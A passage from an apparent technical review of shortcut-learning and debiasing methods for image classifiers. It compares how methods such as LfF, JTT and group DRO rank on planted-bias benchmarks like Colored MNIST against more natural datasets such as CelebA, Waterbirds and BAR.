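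The experiments on weak and rare biases also use planted biases, and by the formula for magnitude, their prevalence is not low at a threshold of 0.1. With a 50% share, every colour has a magnitude of 0.37, so the prevalence is 1. When only one colour is biased, nearly every image of the matching digit has that colour, so each of the other nine colours is evidence against the digit. If the colours are equally common, each of those nine has a magnitude of about 0.29.

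By Kuang and colleagues' classification, the 50% version also contains no neutral images, yet LfF still lost 23 points, so neglect of neutral images can't be the whole explanation. The many conflicting images probably led LfF's biased network to learn the target too, as at a 20% share.

The evidence about natural data is limited. The low figures for COCO and COMPAS each come from one pair of attributes. The researchers also plotted other datasets. The joint distributions of race and income in a census dataset, and of age and creditworthiness in a credit dataset, looked unlike those in the benchmarks. But in CelebA, heavy make-up and gender formed the same diagonal pattern as a planted bias. Natural biases can evidently take either form, and a handful of datasets is too few to tell which is more common.

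Reweighting can also help on natural data. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. On CelebA with hair colour as the target, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 45.56% to 73.13%, but average accuracy fell from 95.75% to 80.49%. The repair here was to show the first network greyscale photographs, which hid hair colour. This raised worst-group accuracy to 81.6% and average accuracy to 86.9%. Group DRO, which uses bias labels, reached 91.5% worst-group accuracy and 92.0% average accuracy.

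Results on text were mixed. On online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 50.9% to 59.5% and lowered average accuracy by less than a point. On MultiNLI, where negation words tend to appear in sentences that contradict another sentence, JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%. The claim that existing methods are "incapable of handling real-world biases" is too strong, but the 15-point loss on CelebA is a serious drawback in any application where most people aren't in the worst group.

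### Several shortcuts at once

Most images can contain a shortcut even when any one pair of biased attributes is rare. If a dataset had 30 independent biased values, each in 8% of its images, 92% of the images would contain at least one. In *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, Zhang, Fryer and colleagues point out that real datasets often contain many correlated features, while debiasing research concentrates on prominent ones such as digit colours and animal backgrounds. In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) find that existing methods do very well on single planted attributes but struggle when several natural ones occur together.

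On Multi-Color MNIST, LfF switches from relying on the left colour to relying on the right one. Li and colleagues traced this to LfF's biased network, which they used to predict whether each image was aligned with each colour. The network was 100% accurate for the left colour and 50% accurate, no better than chance, for the right colour throughout training, so it gave LfF no signal of the second shortcut.

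More recent methods still score low on this dataset. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the pruned subnetworks classified 7.7% of digits correctly when both colours were bias-conflicting, and 13.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 5.2% for ordinary training. An earlier pruning method that uses unbiased data had almost no accuracy gap, but it scored only 35% to 40% on each of the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours.

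Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a more photographic test called UrbanCars. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. They paste the car onto an urban or country background and place another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. Each of these two bias attributes conflicts with the label in 5% of training images, so both conflict in 0.25% if they are independent.

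The table shows how many points accuracy falls when one or both attributes conflict, compared with accuracy on test data weighted like the training set. Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds, and another layer that sets the weight given to each final layer.

| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
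|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO more than doubled the accuracy drop for whichever attribute had no labels. A benchmark with one planted bias would have shown only the improvement on the labeled attribute. Last Layer Ensemble did best without labels for individual images, but its users have to know what the shortcuts are and how to edit them.

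Methods that infer the bias from a network early in training are sensitive to which epoch they use. After one epoch, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When JTT used the mistakes from the first epoch, the background drop shrank to 8.1 points and the object drop grew to 13.3. With mistakes from the second epoch, the background drop grew to 23.3 points and the object drop shrank to 5.3.

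Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why removing one shortcut can hurt. In a simplified linear model, a classifier gets an image right when

$$s_{\text{target}} + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j > 0$$

where each s is the strength of a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose the strengths are 1 for the target, 2 for the background and 1.5 for a watermark. If only the watermark conflicts, the total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the classifier is right. Once it ignores the background, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and it is wrong. The background had been compensating for the misleading watermark. When both shortcuts conflict, however, the total rises from −2.5 to −0.5, so removing one never makes the worst case worse in this model.

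Alavi ran tests on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks as a second shortcut. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the bird's label, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A model can therefore rely more on a second shortcut and still improve overall, and seeing both effects requires the accuracy for each combination of shortcuts.

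### A natural shortcut in ImageNet

The biases in UrbanCars and the watermarked birds are still planted, but Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a natural one in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of its validation photographs of cartons do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% across all 1,000 classes, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. All the models they tested in 2022, including large ones trained on billions of images, relied on the watermark to some extent.

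The watermark is a cue for only one of 1,000 classes, so it is probably very rare, but it can affect any image that contains it. The shortcut may not account for the whole 26.7-point drop, because the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points and the watermark also covers part of the object.

The evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but the carton class has only 50 validation images, so the increase amounts to three images. Training with added watermarks cut the overall drop in accuracy from watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while a measure of background reliance rose only slightly, from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

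### Missing labels and entangled attributes

The watermark was easy to test once the researchers had noticed it. Other natural shortcuts have no labels and no obvious way to edit them into or out of an image. Li and colleagues built a discoverer network that looks for groups of images on which a classifier is less confident. It found that a gender classifier depended on how much of a woman's hair was visible. For a scene classifier, it separated bedrooms by the size of the beds and restaurants by whether they were outdoors. None of these attributes had labels, so Li and colleagues couldn't calculate aligned and conflicting accuracies for them.

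They instead trained scene classifiers on one photo collection, Places, and tested them on another, LSUN. Accuracy was 79.3% with ordinary training, 71.1% with LfF and 80.0% with their own method. LfF's drop in accuracy resembles its drops on weakly biased digits, but we can't identify the cause from this comparison because the two collections may differ in many ways.

Some attributes are hard to separate from the object being classified. Gender in a face photograph, for example, is visible in the face, the hair and often the make-up, so changing it may also change what the classifier is meant to recognise.

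In Alavi's results, image edits raised worst-group accuracy on a planted bias but not on a natural one. UrbanCars images are assembled from separate parts, so they can be edited exactly. Exact edits raised worst-group accuracy there from 20.0% to 94.1%, while edits by a generative model raised it to 72.0%. No exact edit exists for gender in CelebA, and generated edits left worst-group accuracy at 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. The method correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but its quality check never kept the gender edit. In one of three runs it kept one edit for beards and one for an irrelevant feature, and in the other two it kept none.

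## Do methods that win on planted biases also win on natural ones?

Ordinary networks rely on shortcuts in at least some natural datasets, as they do in planted benchmarks. When Nam and colleagues trained one to recognise hair colour in CelebA, it got only 52.5% of bias-conflicting photographs right. But a method that beats ordinary training on coloured digits might not beat it on CelebA. Using a planted benchmark to choose between methods also assumes that their ranking carries over to natural biases, and two methods that help on both datasets could rank differently on each.

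### Nine methods in one comparison

Rankings are easiest to compare when one team runs every method, but many tables combine scores from several papers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, copies its group DRO scores for Waterbirds and CelebA from one paper and its score for Colored MNIST from another. If a method's rank changes between columns of such a table, it could be because the experiments differed.

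In 2022, Lee and colleagues ran all nine methods they compared themselves. Besides the methods described earlier, these included EnD, which adds a training penalty to separate target features from bias features, and Learning Not to Learn, which uses a second branch of the network to remove information about the bias attribute. The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting test images when 0.5% of training images are bias-conflicting, with each method's rank in brackets.

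| Method | Colored MNIST | Biased FFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasEnsemble | 64.3 (1) | 47.9 (8) | 66.0 (2) |
| LfF | 59.1 (2) | 52.5 (5) | 56.0 (4) |
| Feature augmentation | 58.0 (3) | 46.8 (9) | 56.4 (3) |
| EnD | 29.4 (4) | 51.6 (6) | 40.7 (7) |
| Ordinary training | 27.0 (5) | 48.8 (7) | 37.2 (9) |
| Learning Not to Learn | 27.0 (6) | 53.3 (3) | 38.4 (8) |
| SoftCon | 23.4 (7) | 53.4 (2) | 77.7 (1) |
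| HEX | 15.9 (8) | 52.8 (4) | 54.2 (5) |
| ReBias | 12.6 (9) | 54.5 (1) | 42.6 (6) |

BiasEnsemble is first on the digits and eighth on the faces, while ReBias is last on the digits and first on the faces. Lee and colleagues didn't calculate how well the rankings agree, but we can do so from their averages with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. For the digits and the faces, the squared differences add up to 216, so the correlation is −0.80. For the digits and Waterbirds, they add up to 88, which gives +0.27.

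The rank correlation of −0.80 is less reliable than it looks. Only 7.7 points separate first from last on the faces, compared with 51.7 on the digits. The top five methods on the faces are within two points of each other, and the standard deviation between runs there was 1.4 to 4.4 points. ReBias contributes 64 of the 216 in the sum of squared rank differences, and it probably did so badly on the digits because of the network it ran on. Its 2021 score, apparently with its original architecture, would put it first on the digits and change the correlation to −0.20. The nine methods also aren't independent, since feature augmentation and BiasEnsemble both build on LfF's weighting.

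The Waterbirds ranking has a different problem, which is that SoftCon may have called nearly every bird a landbird. Its accuracy over all test birds stays between 77.7% and 78.0% at every bias-conflicting share, while ordinary training improves from 64.2% to 79.2%. About 78% of the birds in the original Waterbirds test set are landbirds. If the 2022 test set has a similar mix, a network that called every bird a landbird would score about 78% on both aligned and conflicting images, and SoftCon scored about that on both at a share of 0.5%. Without SoftCon, the correlation between the digits and Waterbirds rises from +0.27 to +0.60.

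The choice of metric matters even more. If we rank all nine methods by accuracy on the whole test set, the correlation between their ranks on the digits and on Waterbirds is −0.77. LfF and BiasEnsemble are still first or second on the digits, but they fall to ninth and eighth on Waterbirds because they lose so much accuracy on aligned birds.

The next table gives the correlation between Colored MNIST and each of the other datasets, again using bias-conflicting accuracy. The correlation for BAR covers only the seven methods that don't need bias labels for training.

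| Training share | Biased FFHQ | Waterbirds | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.80 | +0.27 | – |
| 1% | +0.17 | +0.22 | +0.64 |
| 2% | −0.30 | −0.27 | – |
| 5% | −0.93 | +0.32 | +0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | −0.18 | +0.29 |

If two rankings are unrelated, their correlation has a standard deviation of 0.35 with nine methods and 0.41 with seven. Only two values in the table are more than two standard deviations from zero, and both are negative. The ranking on BAR agrees best with the ranking on the digits, but the methods' accuracies on BAR are close. At a share of 1%, six of the seven methods are within about nine correctly classified test photographs of each other.

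Biased FFHQ and BAR both consist of unaltered photographs, but the correlation between them is only +0.25 at a share of 1%, and it is negative at 5% (−0.68) and 20% (−0.82). Researchers planted the bias in all four datasets, so these correlations are evidence about transfer between planted biases. Transfer to a natural bias could be better or worse.

Gains don't transfer reliably here either. At a 0.5% share, four of the eight debiasing methods scored below ordinary training on the digits, one by only 0.05 points. All four scored above ordinary training on both the faces and Waterbirds. A team that used the digits to choose methods for further testing would have dropped them.

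### Which benchmarks agree with each other?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods on a wider range of datasets, including several with natural biases. It built on SubpopBench, a library from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which trained more than 10,000 models and found that existing methods help small groups only when training and test data differ in certain ways.

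In the published SubpopBench results, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. Bell and colleagues proposed three tests of whether some benchmarks are better measures than others.

The first is ERM failure, measured as the standard deviation of an ordinary network's accuracy across groups. A debiasing benchmark should make ordinary training do badly on some groups. The second is discriminative power, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. If every method scores about the same, the benchmark can't help anyone choose between them. The third is convergent validity, which is whether a benchmark agrees most with other benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason.

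To apply the third test, Bell and colleagues needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models explain the same data:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

X and Y are the images and labels in the worst test group. M_ERM is an ordinary network, and M_RW is the same network trained with each example weighted by N/N_g, where N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the example's group. Suppose the reweighted network gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.6 and the ordinary network gives it 0.2. That image contributes log(0.6/0.2) to K, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. Discouraging the shortcut helps a lot when K is high and makes little difference when K is near zero.

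Unlike the conditional entropy of the label, K depends on how easily the network can learn the shortcut and the target. Bell and colleagues checked this by altering Waterbirds. Strengthening the correlation between bird and background or adding noise to the birds raised K. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered K, even though the correlation between bird and background was unchanged. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values of K, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets.

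For each benchmark, they then calculated how strongly its worst-group accuracies correlated with those on every other benchmark, and plotted each correlation against the pair's difference in K. The convergent validity score is the slope of a line through these points, with the sign reversed. A score of 0.41 means that the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

The table includes two benchmarks made as checks. Citybirds replaces the Waterbirds backgrounds with urban and rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and the continent is too hard to recognise to be a useful shortcut.

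| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
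| ImageNetBG (objects on backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Colored MNIST was designed to make ordinary training fail badly and to spread methods far apart, and it has the largest ERM failure in the table and nearly the largest discriminative power. But its convergent validity is lower than that of Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert, so a similar K is a weaker sign that another benchmark will rank methods the same way.

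These figures probably don't describe the ten-class Colored MNIST. Bell and colleagues don't specify their version, but they cite the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues that introduced the noisy two-class one. The best worst-group accuracy they report is 71.09%, from LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples. That is just below the 75% ceiling for a network that uses only shape on the noisy two-class version. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists a similar score for LISA, 73.3%, on a two-class version. If Bell and colleagues did use the noisy two-class version, the 0.24 applies to worst-group accuracy on that version, and the convergent validity of bias-conflicting accuracy on ten classes is still unknown.

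The slopes are also rough, because each comes from at most ten other benchmarks. The slopes for the two text datasets are especially hard to interpret, because K for those datasets comes from a language model, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing K between different types of network.

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* describes a related problem in popular benchmarks for performance on unfamiliar data. It argues that ordinary training often scores highest on them because the shortcut does not change in the test data in a way that would hurt an ordinarily trained model. When a method that won on coloured digits brings no improvement on a more natural dataset, the dataset may have no harmful shortcut to remove.

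The same caution applies to the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which means the reweighted network explained the worst group less well than the ordinary one. The difficulty of NICO++ seems to come mainly from something other than a shortcut, so it is a poor test of whether rankings transfer to natural shortcuts.

### Choosing a method for a new dataset

Bell and colleagues also tested whether benchmark results help people choose a method. They treated each dataset in turn as a new problem, found the valid benchmark with the closest K, and used the method that did best on it. They compared this with simply choosing group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, or ReSample, which had the best average over the valid ones. ReSample shows the network examples from small groups more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the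 best score any method achieved in the last column.

| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Winner on the closest benchmark | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 (from CheXpert) | 87.78 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 (from Citybirds) | 75.08 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 (from Waterbirds) | 90.50 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 (from Waterbirds) | 71.09 |
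| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 (from Colored MNIST) | 80.00 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 (from MetaShift) | 37.78 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 (from Citybirds) | 86.98 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 (from NICO++) | – |

The closest benchmark gave the best choice for five of the eight datasets, counting one tie. But its average over all eight was 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for ReSample and 71.5% for group DRO. Without MetaShift, the closest benchmark has the highest average of the three rules.

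MetaShift is also the only case in which someone would have chosen a method because it won on Colored MNIST. That method, LISA, scored 72.31% on MetaShift, 7.69 points below ReSample's 80.00%. On Colored MNIST, LISA had beaten ReSample by 0.10 points, 71.09% to 70.99%. Both scores were near the ceiling that the wrong labels probably impose, so LISA's lead may be random. Colored MNIST also wasn't a close match for MetaShift, with a K of 0.80 against 0.18. The comparison may slightly favour ReSample, because the average used to select it seems to include MetaShift.

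Waterbirds and Citybirds are a better test of whether a ranking can transfer under ideal conditions, because they share the same birds, number of images per group and K. LISA won on Waterbirds, but on Citybirds it scored 2.0 points below the winner and 0.9 below group DRO. The Citybirds winner came within 0.3 points of the best score on Waterbirds. The top method therefore differs even between two nearly identical benchmarks, although choosing the other benchmark's winner lowers the score only slightly.

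Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, is the most realistic problem in the table. The method chosen using the closest benchmark beat group DRO there by 0.6 points. Bell and colleagues note that Dollar Street has a low K and question whether removing shortcuts is the right way to help networks recognise objects from poorly represented regions.

### Do the gains carry over?

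The best early evidence that gains on planted biases transfer to natural ones comes from Nam and colleagues' 2020 tests of LfF. The method raised bias-conflicting accuracy by 29.4 points on Colored MNIST with a bias-conflicting share of 1%. On CelebA, the gain was almost the same for hair colour, at 28.7 points, but only 11.7 points for heavy make-up.

On BAR, LfF reached an average accuracy of 62.98%, compared with 59.74% for ReBias and 51.85% for ordinary training. LfF improved on ordinary training for all six actions, including climbing, which rose from 59.1% to 79.4%, and throwing, from 28.6% to 33.7%. These are averages of three runs, and ordinary training varied by about six points between runs, so LfF's 11-point gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

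Later experiments found smaller gains. When Li and colleagues reran the CelebA experiment with a different rule for choosing the checkpoint, the average over the four groups rose by only about a point. In 2022, Lee and colleagues added bias-conflicting photographs to BAR's training set. LfF gained 0.6 points when these photographs made up 1% of the set, lost 0.4 at 5%, and gained 1.3 at 20%. Kuang and colleagues measured a gain of 2.4 points on BAR.

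Kuang and colleagues also ran LfF and three related methods on several other datasets. The table gives bias-conflicting accuracy for the two versions of Colored MNIST and the reported accuracy for NICO, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts.

| Method | Digits, ten biased colours | Digits, one biased colour | BAR | NICO | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.5 | 85.2 | 35.3 | 42.6 | 56.5 |
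| LfF | 65.6 | 58.0 | 37.7 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Feature augmentation | 68.3 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 56.8 |
| BiasEnsemble with LfF | 66.9 | 80.0 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 53.0 |
| BiasEnsemble with feature augmentation | 67.5 | 77.6 | 62.7 | 39.6 | 53.9 |

On the standard digits, with ten biased colours, all four debiasing methods beat ordinary training by 17 to 20 points. All four also beat it on BAR, but only two did on NICO. Only one did on Waterbirds, by 0.2 points. None beat it on the digits with one biased colour. On digits with no bias, the four methods scored 10 to 24 points below ordinary training.

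The rankings follow a similar pattern. Their correlation with the standard digits, calculated from the table, is +0.90 for BAR, +0.40 for Waterbirds, −0.60 for NICO and −0.40 for the digits with one biased colour. With five methods, chance gives a standard deviation of 0.5, so none of these is conclusive, but BAR agrees with the digits in both this study and the 2022 one. Ordinary training moves from last place on the standard digits to first on those with one biased colour. That comparison is perhaps the most informative, because only the structure of the bias differs.

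K may help explain where gains appear. In Kuang and colleagues' results for Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy rose by 27.6 points on CelebA and 8.6 on CivilComments, and fell by 3.4 on MultiNLI. Bell and colleagues' values of K for these datasets are 2.39, 1.00 and −0.15, so the method helped most where the shortcut caused most of the difficulty. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and one of the K values comes from a different type of network. But the pattern makes sense, because removing a shortcut does little when the shortcut isn't the main problem.

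Recent methods also have mixed results. When Seo and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation accuracy, BiasEdit, which edits images using a vision-language model, had the highest bias-conflicting accuracy on Colored MNIST, Biased FFHQ, and Dogs and Cats, and the second highest on Waterbirds. This is one of the clearer cases of a winner on digits also doing well on photographs, though researchers had set the bias in all four datasets.

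In Alavi's experiments, edited images helped greatly on UrbanCars but not on the natural gender bias in CelebA. By contrast, Vitry and colleagues' concept-based correction helped on CelebA and Waterbirds but not on Colored MNIST, so a toy dataset can also make a method look worse than it is.

### Are bias labels worth the cost?

Labelling the bias attribute of every training image is expensive, so developers need to know whether methods that use these labels do better than methods that don't.

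In Nam and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, LfF used no bias labels, yet its accuracy on bias-conflicting samples was 2.7 to 6.4 points higher than group DRO's across the four bias-conflicting shares. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) reports a larger difference for logit correction, which adjusts a network's outputs using a biased network's predictions and uses bias labels only for validation. At the lowest share, its average accuracy on group-balanced test digits was 71.3%, compared with 63.1% for group DRO, and it was also ahead at the other three shares. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, logit correction and group DRO were each ahead at two of the four shares.

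The order reverses on CelebA. Group DRO's bias-conflicting accuracy was 2.2 points higher than LfF's when the target was hair colour and 4.8 points higher when it was heavy make-up, although the second difference is about as large as the variation between LfF's runs. In Kuang and colleagues' experiments on hair colour, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 18 points higher than that of Just Train Twice, which doesn't train with bias labels.

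Group size is a likely reason that group labels are more useful on CelebA than on coloured digits. Group DRO estimates the loss of each group separately. When only 0.5% of the coloured digits are bias-conflicting, each conflicting group has so few images that the model can easily memorise them. CelebA has only four groups, all much larger.

Labels also have to describe suitable groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling with different ways of grouping the data, using handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. Some groupings improved worst-group accuracy, while others lowered it below the baseline. Developers who relied only on the coloured digits could decide not to pay for labels that would help on a dataset like CelebA. Those who did pay would still have to choose the right attributes to label.
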